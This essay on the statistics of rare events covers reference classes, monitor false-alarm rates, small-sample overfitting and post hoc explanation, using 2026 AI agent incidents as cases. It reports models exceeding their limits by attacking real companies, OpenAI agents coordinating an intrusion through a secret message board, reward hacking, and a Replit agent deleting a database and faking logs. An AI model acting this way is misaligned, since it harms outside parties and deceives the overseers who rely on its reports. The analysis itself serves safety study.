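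A narrower class would contain cases more like the one in question, but fewer of them. Analysts with thousands of events can test which of several classes predicts best, but four events are too few for that. Analysts also can't assume that one model's rate will hold for the next. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took the harmful actions in 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took them in about 30%. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. An analyst with data on only one of the two companies would have predicted the wrong direction for the other.

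### Warning signs for rare events

A low base rate also makes warning signs misleading. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen explained why in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* (1955), a paper on tests for identifying people with a particular disorder or a likely problem. Clinicians tended to judge a test by how well it separated two groups. Meehl and Rosen argued that its usefulness also depends on how common the condition is where the clinician works, and that a test for a rare condition can produce more errors than assuming nobody has it.

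Suppose one agent run in 1,000 involves serious misconduct, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 5% of the rest. In 100,000 runs there are 100 bad ones, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 flags are correct, which is less than 2%. Someone who called every run harmless would make 100 mistakes, compared with 5,005 for someone who relied on the monitor.

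The monitor can still be useful. A flagged run is about 18 times as likely to be bad as an average one, and a reviewer would find nine-tenths of the misconduct by reading 5,085 runs instead of 100,000. The first stage of Anthropic's wider scan worked this way. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, with one incident for every 2.3 million flags. Such a flag would be worthless as an accusation, but this stage reduced the number of transcripts for Claude to review by 98%. If Claude had then wrongly reported just one in 1,000 of the flagged transcripts, people would have had about 9,200 false cases to check.

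When engineers measure a monitor on a set of cases rich in incidents, its flags will be correct less often once they use it where incidents are rarer. On runs like AISI's, where 21% went wrong, the imaginary monitor's flags would be correct 83% of the time. On ordinary runs, with the same detection and false alarm rates, they would be correct less than 2% of the time. For half of its flags to be correct there, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 1,100. To show that a monitor is that good, a developer would need more than 3,000 harmless examples without a single false alarm, by the rule of three, so a few dozen aren't enough.

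### From small events to very large ones

The rates so far count events regardless of size. A threat model of a catastrophe needs the chance of an event much larger than most or all of those on record, which analysts sometimes extrapolate from the smaller ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did this for the attacks of September 11, 2001. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist events between 1968 and 2007 to estimate the probability that at least one would be as deadly as the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their figure.

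The sizes of terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data and fitted a curve to the remaining events with at least ten deaths. One curve that fits well is a power law, in which the probability of a size x is proportional to x^−2.4. Under this curve, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare, and each deadly event has about a one in 37,000 chance of reaching the size of the New York attack. The chance of at least one such attack in 13,274 events is then 30%.

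They then repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Each time they drew a new dataset at random from the old one, with some events appearing twice or more and others not at all, and fitted the curve again. This procedure, the bootstrap, shows how much the answer depends on which events happened to be in the record. They also tried two other curves, and a version of the power law that chose its own minimum size:

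| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, at least ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, minimum size estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The range is wide mainly because the data don't show which of the three kinds of curve is right. Statistical tests found no significant difference in how well they fit. The curves nearly coincide where there are many events but separate where there are almost none. The New York attack killed 2,749 people, and the next largest event in the database killed about 500. The estimate for an attack as large as New York's also depends on the minimum size of attack included in the fit. In 15% of the repetitions, the procedure set that minimum at four or five deaths instead of nine or ten, which produced a heavier tail.

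The reference class problem also arises here. When Clauset and Woodard used only international attacks, which make up 12% of the database, the estimated chance rose to 48%. But the full database includes every international attack, so the chance of an attack that large can't be lower for all attacks than for international ones alone. The two central estimates therefore can't both be right, though their intervals overlap, so sampling error could explain the conflict. Splitting the attacks by type of weapon and combining the results gave 56%.

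The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied even more. With 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, the three curves gave a 4–12% chance of another attack on that scale. With 2,000 a year, they gave 19–46%, and with 10,000 a year, 64–94%. The forecast therefore depended most on the future number of attacks, which had to be assumed.

Even the intervals may be too narrow. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data with known answers, using six set-ups, each with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 events. In four set-ups, the 90% intervals for the chance of a catastrophe contained the true value about as often as they should, but in the other two they did so only 64% and 71% of the time. Cui and colleagues also note that the method makes a strong assumption that each attack's death toll is an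 independent draw from a single unchanging distribution.

Still, the method answered the original question of whether an attack that large was a statistical freak. It probably was not, since all of the curves put the chance well above 1%. *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard's reply to their critics, argues that the smooth pattern of sizes suggests that frequent small attacks can inform estimates of rare large ones. An estimate between 6% and 67% is enough to reject the idea of a freak event, but it would be little use for setting an insurance premium.

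AI incidents provide much less data. The six serious incidents of 2026 have no common measure of size comparable to deaths. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI in the same way. There are too few deaths for a good trend line, and any line would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. It would also describe current systems, while people are worried about future ones.

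### The dispute over extinction

Many researchers and forecasters have published estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these estimates. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic.

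Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no usable reference class, so forecasters cannot estimate its probability from past frequencies the way car insurers do. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Forecasters also lack a theory of AI from which they could deduce the probability. They can partly do this for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it would do.

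That leaves personal judgement, where estimates differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections) tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, at least 100 times smaller. Good records on ordinary questions don't settle who is right, because exposing someone who exaggerates very small risks takes an impractically large number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting.

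Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, defends such estimates by arguing that events that seem unique still belong to reference classes. A Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this example and agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think extinction from AI would be much more unique than a Greek exit. They seem right, since the classes proposed for a Greek exit consist of things that governments have done many times.

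The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian thinking. On a Bayesian view, a probability expresses a degree of belief, and people can have degrees of belief about things that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, but that these particular ones lack justification. If Hájek is right that subjectivists have a reference class problem too, calling the number a belief doesn't justify it.

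In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy, alongside tools such as scenario planning, and that they let others track who predicts AI progress well. This is persuasive for forecasts that come due within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones. It is much less persuasive for forecasts of extinction by 2100, which nobody will be able to check in time.

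A reader who commented on the essay found what may be its weakest point. If the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary, yet Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The essay's answer is that anyone who wants the state to limit people's freedom has the burden of proof. Someone who gives more weight to preventing disasters could reject that political principle and still accept all of the essay's statistical arguments.

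Another reader pointed out that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk, so a single probability of extinction isn't enough. With asteroids, they can compare the estimated danger with and without intervention. With AI, it isn't clear what "without intervention" would mean, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a position between the two camps. Lohn accepts that there is little empirical evidence and that expert judgement may be the best available, but argues that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. For instance, they could ask how high the risk would have to be before a given safeguard was worth its cost. If the answer were 0.1%, they could adopt the safeguard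 without settling whether the 3% or the 0.38% estimate was closer to the truth. If it were 1%, the decision would depend on which group was right.

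## Why a detailed model fails on few cases

A single rate is the same for every run, but a company deciding where to put its safeguards wants to know which jobs are dangerous. So analysts add conditions to the threat model, such as a long job, a failed tool or an open internet connection. Each condition could make the model more accurate, but the analysts must estimate its effect from the same few incidents.

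### Bias and variance

Suppose an agent oversteps its limits in 20% of short jobs and 30% of long ones, and a company runs equal numbers of each. The company's analysts don't know these rates. They log ten test runs of each kind. They can use these runs to estimate either one rate for all jobs or a separate rate for each kind.

The single rate will come out at 25% on average, which is five percentage points too high for short jobs and five too low for long ones. This is bias, the error that would remain if the analysts repeated the exercise many times and averaged the results. Separate rates have no bias, but each depends on only ten runs, so they change more from one set of test runs to the next. Variance measures this instability, as the average squared distance between an estimate and its own long-run average. When analysts use an estimate to predict whether a new job will go wrong, the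 error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

The noise comes from the new job. A job either goes wrong or doesn't, so even someone who knew the true rates could not predict every outcome. In this example the noise is 1,850 squared percentage points for both methods. The other two parts differ:

| Method | Bias² | Variance, 10 runs of each kind | Bias² + variance | Variance, 100 runs of each kind | Bias² + variance |
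| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rate for all jobs | 25 | 93 | 118 | 9 | 34 |
| Separate rates | 0 | 185 | 185 | 19 | 19 |

With ten runs of each kind of job, the single rate predicts better than separate rates, even though it ignores a real difference between the jobs. Separate rates predict better only with more than 37 runs of each kind.

Each additional yes/no condition doubles the number of kinds of job. Five conditions make 32 kinds, so AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 would provide little more than one run for each on average. An analyst who estimated the rate for each kind separately would put many of the rates at 0% or 100% based on a single run.

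### Fifty features and four incidents

Analysts rarely know beforehand which conditions matter, so they look through many. Suppose they check four incidents for 50 yes/no features, each present in half of all jobs and unrelated to the incidents and to the other features. The chance that all four incidents have a particular feature is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The chance that no feature appears in all four is (15/16)⁵⁰, or 4%. The analysts therefore have a 96% chance of finding at least one feature that all four incidents share, and will find about three on average.

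Now suppose they also pull the records of four ordinary jobs in which nothing went wrong, and look for a feature that separates the two groups perfectly. Either all four incidents have it and no ordinary job does, or the reverse. For one feature the chance is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1/128. For at least one of the 50 it is

1 − (127/128)⁵⁰ ≈ 32%

The 32% includes features that the incidents lack and the ordinary jobs have, which the 96% did not. If the analysts count only features that the incidents have and the ordinary jobs lack, the four comparison cases cut the chance of a false lead from 96% to 18%, and the average number of false leads from three to 0.2. Each extra comparison case halves the average number of false leads. With seven ordinary jobs, the chance of a perfect split in either direction would be just under 5%. Ordinary jobs are plentiful, so any company that keeps its logs can easily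 add comparison cases.

But even a true cause may not perfectly separate incidents from ordinary jobs. At the invented company with the password problem, a tool failed in 6,000 jobs and only three of those ended in unauthorised access. If the failures caused the incidents, a large enough set of ordinary jobs would still include some with failed tools. The analysts would then have to compare how common tool failures are among incidents and among ordinary jobs, and with four incidents they could estimate the first rate only very roughly.

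### How many events a formula needs

Medical researchers have studied for decades how many cases they need to fit a given number of features. They often use logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, called a coefficient, and converts the weighted total into a probability. A well-known rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per variable, or feature. Events are the outcomes to be predicted, such as deaths (or the patients without the outcome, if there are fewer of those).

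*A simulation study of the number of events per variable* (Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues, 1996) supported the rule. It started with a heart trial in which 252 of 673 patients died and seven variables predicted death, or 36 events per variable. It then generated 500 artificial samples at each of several lower ratios, down to two, and compared the fitted coefficients with those from the full trial. It found no major problems at ten or more events per variable. Below ten, the coefficients were biased, the confidence intervals were unreliable, and more variables had a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction.

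Researchers sometimes apply the rule to the total number of subjects instead of the number who had the outcome. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a 2026 study of surgical patients, planned for ten patients per variable. Only 18 of its 115 patients had the outcome, so its six-variable formula had about three events per variable. The researchers acknowledged the mistake and called the formula exploratory. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search instead of the three incidents they contained.

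Later simulation studies reached different conclusions about the ten-event threshold. Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007), in *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable*, found many situations in which fewer events were enough, while another team found substantial problems even above ten. To find out why the results differed, Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, ran 465 scenarios with 10,000 artificial datasets each. Part of the reason was separation, the statistical term for the perfect split in the 50-feature example. When a feature separates the groups perfectly, the standard fitting method has no finite answer, and the software returns a huge coefficient that depends on its settings. Researchers commonly discarded such datasets, which removed the ones with the strongest apparent associations and made small samples look safer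 than they were.

Van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the rule of ten events per variable is weak. In their simulations, standard logistic regression exaggerated the strength of real associations in small samples, and some exaggeration remained even at 150 events per variable. Adding people without the outcome reduced the exaggeration without adding events, which is another reason to keep logs of ordinary runs. A correction by the statistician David Firth, which penalises extreme coefficients, nearly eliminated the bias. It also gave usable answers for separated data, where the variables perfectly distinguish people with the outcome from those without it.

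Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, replaced the single ratio with four calculations. A researcher works out how many people are needed to estimate the overall risk precisely, to keep the average error of individual predictions small, and to limit overfitting by two different measures, and then uses the largest answer. The number of events needed per coefficient varies a good deal. To predict pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication affecting 5% of the women in their example, a formula with 30 candidate coefficients needs at least 5,249 women and 263 events, or about nine events per coefficient. A formula with as many candidates for predicting whether a blood clot will recur needs 692 events, or 23 per coefficient.

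Riley and colleagues stress that overfitting depends on every candidate coefficient, meaning every one the researcher considered, including those left out of the final formula. An analyst who checks 50 features and keeps the best one faces the overfitting risk of 50 features, even though the finished threat model includes only one.

AISI's nine events are too few for even a single feature under the rule of ten. Riley and colleagues calculate that estimating a 20% risk to within five percentage points takes at least 246 cases, even for a formula with no features. By their method, if a single feature explained 15% of the variation that a formula could explain, limiting overfitting would take about 90 runs, and AISI had 43. These standards come from medicine, and an AI laboratory might accept a rougher estimate than a hospital would, but four incidents are too few by any of them.

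### Why predictions get worse on new cases, and how shrinkage helps

Fitting a formula means setting its coefficients to match the data as closely as possible, including any patterns due to chance. A feature that happened to be common among the incidents gets too large a coefficient, so the overfitted formula's predictions are too extreme for new cases.

Statisticians measure overfitting with the calibration slope. A slope of one means the predictions are spread correctly for new cases, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. *Development and internal validation of a parsimonious model for neurological deterioration*, a 2026 study of stroke patients after surgeons had removed a clot, used only five coefficients, but its slope was still 0.731 after correction for overfitting. If nothing else were wrong with the formula, a patient with a predicted risk of 90% would actually have a risk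 of about 83%, and one with a predicted risk of 10% would have about 17%. The researchers calculated that, under one plausible assumption, they would have needed 425 patients, more than they had.

Shrinkage reduces the problem by pulling predictions back towards the average. One simple version multiplies every coefficient by the same factor S, which *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* gives as

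S = 1 − Q/LR

The shrinkage factor S is 1 − Q/LR, where Q is the number of candidate coefficients and LR, the likelihood ratio statistic, measures how much better the formula fits than one with no features. A useless feature raises LR by about one on average through chance, so Q/LR is roughly the share of the improvement that chance would explain. Suppose a formula with five features has an LR of 20 and estimates that a failed tool multiplies the odds of an incident by four. The coefficient is the logarithm of that multiplier, and it is shrunk by multiplying it by S. If the analysts considered only those five features, S is 0.75, and the estimated multiplier falls from 4 to 2.8. If they considered 15 and kept the best five, S is 0.25, and it falls to 1.4.

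Shrinkage adds some bias but usually removes more variance. In the example of the short and long jobs, the analysts could set each estimate halfway between the rate for that kind of job and the single rate. With ten runs of each kind, bias² and variance would then add up to 122, close to the 118 for the single rate. With 100 runs of each kind, they would add up to 18, slightly less than with either of the other methods. A Bayesian prior can have a similar effect, as it did for the sceptic who estimated 7% from AISI's nine bad runs. A more extreme approach is to give every feature the same weight instead of estimating the weights.

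Shrinkage is least reliable on small datasets, where analysts need it most. Riley and colleagues point out that researchers must estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same small dataset. If a formula fits very well by luck, LR will be high and S will be close to one, so the formula will be corrected too little. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021) note in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* that even the newer recommended sample sizes prevent excessive overfitting only on average across many datasets. A single dataset, which is all that analysts of AI incidents usually have, may still do worse.

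### The best of many trading strategies

Investment firms have much more data than AI safety analysts, but they can also try many more models on it. A firm tests a trading strategy with a backtest, a simulation of how much money the strategy would have made on past prices. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated how good the best backtest will look if none of the strategies works (*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, 2014).

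The Sharpe ratio measures a strategy's performance as its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much that return varies. Over one year, the measured ratio of a worthless strategy follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about one. Someone who tries ten worthless strategies should expect the best to score 1.57. Over y years the standard deviation falls to 1/√y, so a high score by luck becomes less likely with a longer record, but more likely with each additional strategy tried.

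For N independent strategies that are all worthless, Bailey and colleagues derive the length of record at which the best one would still be expected to reach a given Sharpe ratio. That length is always below

2 ln(N) ÷ (Sharpe ratio)²

For 45 strategies and a ratio of one, this bound is 7.6 years, while their fuller formula gives five. The best of 45 worthless strategies should score about 2.24 standard deviations above zero. Over five years a standard deviation is 0.45, so the best score should be about one. They therefore warn that a firm with five years of data should try no more than 45 variants, and a firm with two years no more than seven.

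To show how convincing a lucky result can be, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of daily prices at random and tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule. The best version bought on the 11th business day of the month and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard test gave less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. The test was wrong because it did not account for the other versions tried.

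A strategy that did well by luck can lose money afterwards, rather than just earn nothing. If performance tends to reverse after a good run, the strategy with the best past results can be expected to lose money next.

If a firm tested 128 independent trading strategies on one year of data, the best would have an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6 even if all of them were worthless. Incident analysts face the same problem, since a threat model with seven optional conditions has 128 versions. Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the risk of overfitting without knowing how many versions the researcher tried. Readers of an incident report can't assess that risk if the report gives one cause without listing the alternatives. The analysts themselves may not know how many versions they tried if they made some of their choices after seeing the data.

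### Overfitting without any coefficients

Most threat models are written descriptions with no coefficients to shrink, but they can still overfit through the conditions they list. A description of Anthropic's four incidents could list everything they had in common, including the outside partner and the lone agent. Each condition would make the description sound more precise, but would also exclude future incidents that don't meet it.

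Suppose the analysts list every one of the 50 random features on which the four incidents agree, whether all four have it or all four lack it. On average the list will have about six conditions. If it has k conditions, an ordinary job matches all of them with probability (1/2)ᵏ, so the chance that none of the four ordinary jobs matches the whole list is (1 − (1/2)ᵏ)⁴. Averaged over the possible values of k, this is about 87%. A list of meaningless features will therefore usually separate the two groups perfectly, whereas the chance that at least one of the 50 features does so on its own is only 32%.

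The list will usually fail on the next incident. A feature causes a failure if the first four incidents agreed on it, which has a probability of 1/8, and the fifth differs, which has a probability of 1/2. Each feature therefore has a 1/16 chance of causing a failure, and the chance that the fifth incident meets every condition across 50 features is (15/16)⁵⁰, or about 4%. The threat model would describe every past incident correctly and usually exclude every comparison case, but it would miss about 96% of new incidents.

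Social scientists have argued about a formal version of this problem in qualitative comparative analysis, a method that searches a modest number of cases, such as countries or revolutions, for combinations of yes/no conditions that lead to an outcome. Critics have run the method on random data and found that it often returns a combination anyway. Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, says this happens because the method's designers did not intend it as a statistical technique and gave it no check against chance. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, found in simulations that the method often needs a large dataset to recover even a fairly simple set of true causes. Some defenders reply that it can tell real patterns from random ones if researchers use few conditions relative to the number of cases.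 With four incidents, they could use very few.

Deleting a condition from a written threat model has much the same effect as shrinking a coefficient. Deleting too many can leave a claim like "an agent may overstep its limits", which fits every incident but gives engineers nothing to test. The conditions most worth keeping are those supported by evidence from outside the incidents, such as an experiment that changes one condition and holds the others fixed. Experiments can also supply the missing events. At the 80% rate in Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, 100 runs would produce about 80 with a harmful action and 20 without. The old rule of ten counts the smaller group, so this would be enough to study one or two conditions. Because all 100 runs would be copies of one incident, they could help identify which details matter in that situation but not which matter elsewhere.

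## Explanations chosen after the outcome is known

An analyst who tries 128 versions of a threat model and reports the best one could, in principle, correct for the number tried. But most people who review incidents would truthfully say that they tried only one. They read the logs, saw what looked like the cause and wrote it down. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a single analysis chosen after seeing the data can mislead as badly as a search through many.

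### One test that could have been another

Gelman and Loken were writing mainly about psychology, where researchers usually report a p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as strong as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. They distinguish four procedures, where y stands for the data, T for the test and φ for the researcher's choices, such as which people to exclude:

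- In a fixed test, T(y), there is only one way to analyse the data.
- In a preregistered test, T(y; φ), there are several ways, and the researcher commits to one before seeing the data.
- In a data-dependent test, T(y; φ(y)), the researcher looks at the data, makes choices that seem sensible in light of them, and runs one test. Different data would have led to different choices.
- In fishing, the researcher runs many tests and reports the best result.

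Gelman and Loken think that researchers seldom fish for results but often let the data influence which test they run. Researchers who hear this criticism often take it as an accusation of fishing. They reply that they ran only one test, but that doesn't show they chose it in advance.

Choosing what to test after seeing the data can double the rate of false alarms, even if the analyst runs only one test. Suppose she wants to know whether deadlines make agents overstep their limits, and in fact they don't. She has equal numbers of short and long jobs. She notices that the difference between jobs with and without deadlines is larger among the long ones, reasons that pressure builds up over time, and tests only those. If the difference had been larger among the short jobs, she would have reasoned that a short job leaves no slack, and tested those instead. Her chance of a significant result is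 then 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, instead of the nominal 5%. With eight groups to choose from, it would be 34%, the same as if she had tested all eight and reported the best result.

In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), Gelman and Loken discuss a study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, which found that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink shirts. Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test that hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But the hypothesis left open which shades count as red, which days count as fertile, which ages to include, and whether to combine groups of women or compare them. Another team published a study of ovulation and voting in the same journal and year as Beall and Tracy's. It used similar methods but different fertile days and different rules for excluding data, and it reported a difference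 between single and married women where Beall and Tracy had reported one overall effect. Both teams reported statistically significant results, and neither had preregistered its choices.

A p-value is a claim about data that researchers might have collected but didn't, so it is correct only if they would have run the same test on those data too. Gelman and Loken therefore criticise researchers for tests they never ran, though they admit that this sounds paradoxical. They also accept that nearly all research, including their own, involves choices made after looking at the data. They consider the problem serious when effects are small, measurements are noisy and samples are small. An incident reviewer with a complete log may have excellent measurements, but four incidents are a very small sample.

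### The Keys to the White House

People who explain past elections have the same freedom, and one such explanation has been used to make public forecasts for four decades. In 1981 the American historian Allan Lichtman and the Russian geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok developed the Keys to the White House, a checklist of 13 true-or-false statements. If five or fewer are false, the party in the White House should win the next election; otherwise it should lose. Wikipedia's *The Keys to the White House* traces the method to Keilis-Borok's work on predicting earthquakes. In *Two wizards bickering*, a news story about the 2024 race, Lichtman explains that the party keeps power if there is stability and otherwise loses it.

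Lichtman and Keilis-Borok chose statements, called keys, that separated the ruling party's wins from its losses in the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980. Each key counts equally, which limits overfitting because there are no weights to adjust. They had more freedom in choosing the keys and deciding whether each was true. NewsNation's *Allan Lichtman taking time to assess why he was wrong* lists all 13. Some are matters of record, such as whether the sitting president is running, but others need judgement, including social unrest, scandal and the charisma of each candidate. Anyone who judges these for a past election already knows who won, and winners tend to look charismatic afterwards. Judgement alone can also decide a forecast. If four of the other nine keys are false, the total number of false keys could be anything from four to eight, depending on the answers for unrest, scandal and the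 two candidates' charisma.

Still, Lichtman published his forecasts before the outcomes were known, which few incident analysts do. That makes the 11 elections from 1984 to 2024 held-out cases. His score depends on whether the keys are supposed to predict the popular vote or the presidency. He picked Al Gore in 2000, who won only the popular vote, and Donald Trump in 2016, who won only the presidency. In 2024 he picked Kamala Harris, who won neither.

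| What the keys predict | Misses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The popular vote | 2016, 2024 | 9 of 11 |
| The presidency | 2000, 2024 | 9 of 11 |
| The popular vote until 2012, then the presidency | 2024 | 10 of 11 |

Coin tosses would get at least nine right about 3% of the time and at least ten right about 0.6% of the time, so the choice of target makes the record look considerably more impressive. A coin is also a low standard, since several of these elections weren't close. The Washington Times (2024) counted by the popular vote and treated 2016 as the one exception before 2024.

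The critics' main complaint is about the switch in the last row. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* argues that Lichtman did not predict it correctly, because he had written that year that the keys "predict the popular vote". Lichtman replied that he had changed what the keys predicted for 2016, but The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* disputes his timeline. The change would have been legitimate if he had announced it before the vote, but making it afterwards would turn a miss into a success.

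Lichtman's 2024 forecast was clearly wrong. He had predicted that Harris would be the next president, as American University's *Harris or Trump* records, and he admitted his mistake. He explained in FOX 5 NY's *Predictor Allan Lichtman was wrong about Trump’s win* that the keys depend on a rational, pragmatic electorate, and that there had been so much misinformation that this assumption no longer held. He may be right. But if Harris had won, nobody would have counted the misinformation against the keys. To make the explanation testable, Lichtman would have to say before the next election how much misinformation is enough to override the keys, and how to measure it.

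### Choices in an incident review

Anthropic's July report covered three AI incidents, each with a different Claude model. Only the newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. If the oldest model had been the one to stop, a reviewer could as easily have written that newer models are more persistent. In September Anthropic reported that when it restarted the newest model from points in its own transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

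The reviewer also has to decide where the story starts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Agents spent much of that week using a secret message board to coordinate an attack, so a review of that week alone will mostly be about agents. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) starts the story earlier, which brings in how the company responded to the warning signs.

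According to Anthropic's September account of Mythos 5, the company trained two versions of the model. One was trained with exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The other was trained without them, and Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Someone who starts the explanation at that choice would conclude that a product decision was the cause.

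Analysts also have to decide what to record as a cause. In the Mythos 5 incident, the candidates include the open internet connection, the misleading instructions and the lack of real-time monitoring. The model also explained away signs that its surroundings were real, and a security company's scanner then leaked its credentials to the model. Changing almost any of these would probably have reduced the harm. But the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the unauthorised access to misconfigured test environments. A researcher who tallied causes from entries like this one would count the incident only as a configuration problem.

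### Do the rival accounts conflict?

In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on operations, but it later revised that judgement twice. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named one failure of operational security and two alignment issues, meaning faults in the models' own goals or conduct. The models had engaged in motivated reasoning, and they were willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment kept both alignment issues but called them biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning and acknowledged that Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

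OpenAI also partly blamed its models. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, quotes the company as identifying four patterns of misalignment behind the Hugging Face intrusion. They include reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and persistence on tasks that seem impossible.

Thallam (2026) disagrees in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Thallam attributes the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty testing environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and denies that the models outsmarted the people overseeing them.

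*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) seems to support Thallam. The paper surveys 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models from March 2016 to January 2026, before the summer's incidents. It assesses whether safeguards in the harness, the software around a model, could have prevented each one. These safeguards include permission checks, output filters and sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running code. The paper codes 40 incidents as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. It codes the remaining one, which involved Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, CICERO, as mainly a problem with the model's internal goals.

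Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate how the models in Anthropic's four incidents reached the internet from why they attacked real companies there. A misconfiguration gave them access, but it doesn't explain the attacks, since an open connection only makes an attack possible. Anthropic accepts both points, calling the configuration error the proximate cause and saying that it exposed misaligned behaviour its audits had missed.

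Ng and colleagues asked what could have blocked the harm, but an incident that a harness could have prevented may also be the model's fault. In one example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and created false logs to hide the deletion. A permission check could have stopped the agent, but so could training that made it respect the freeze. If Ng and colleagues had asked whether a better-behaved model would have avoided each incident, many of the 40 might have counted as alignment failures. They describe the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not causal proof of every case. But they also write that training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive" in several cases, including Replit's, which the way they classified the incidents can't show.

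Some of the conflict is real. Thallam's account fits Anthropic's incidents, where the models needed no skill to get out, but it fits OpenAI's less well. Established security practices might have limited the damage there, but the models got past a barrier that the people running them believed would hold. If a faulty environment means one with an accidental opening, the account doesn't cover the UK AI Security Institute's environment, which was deliberately open.

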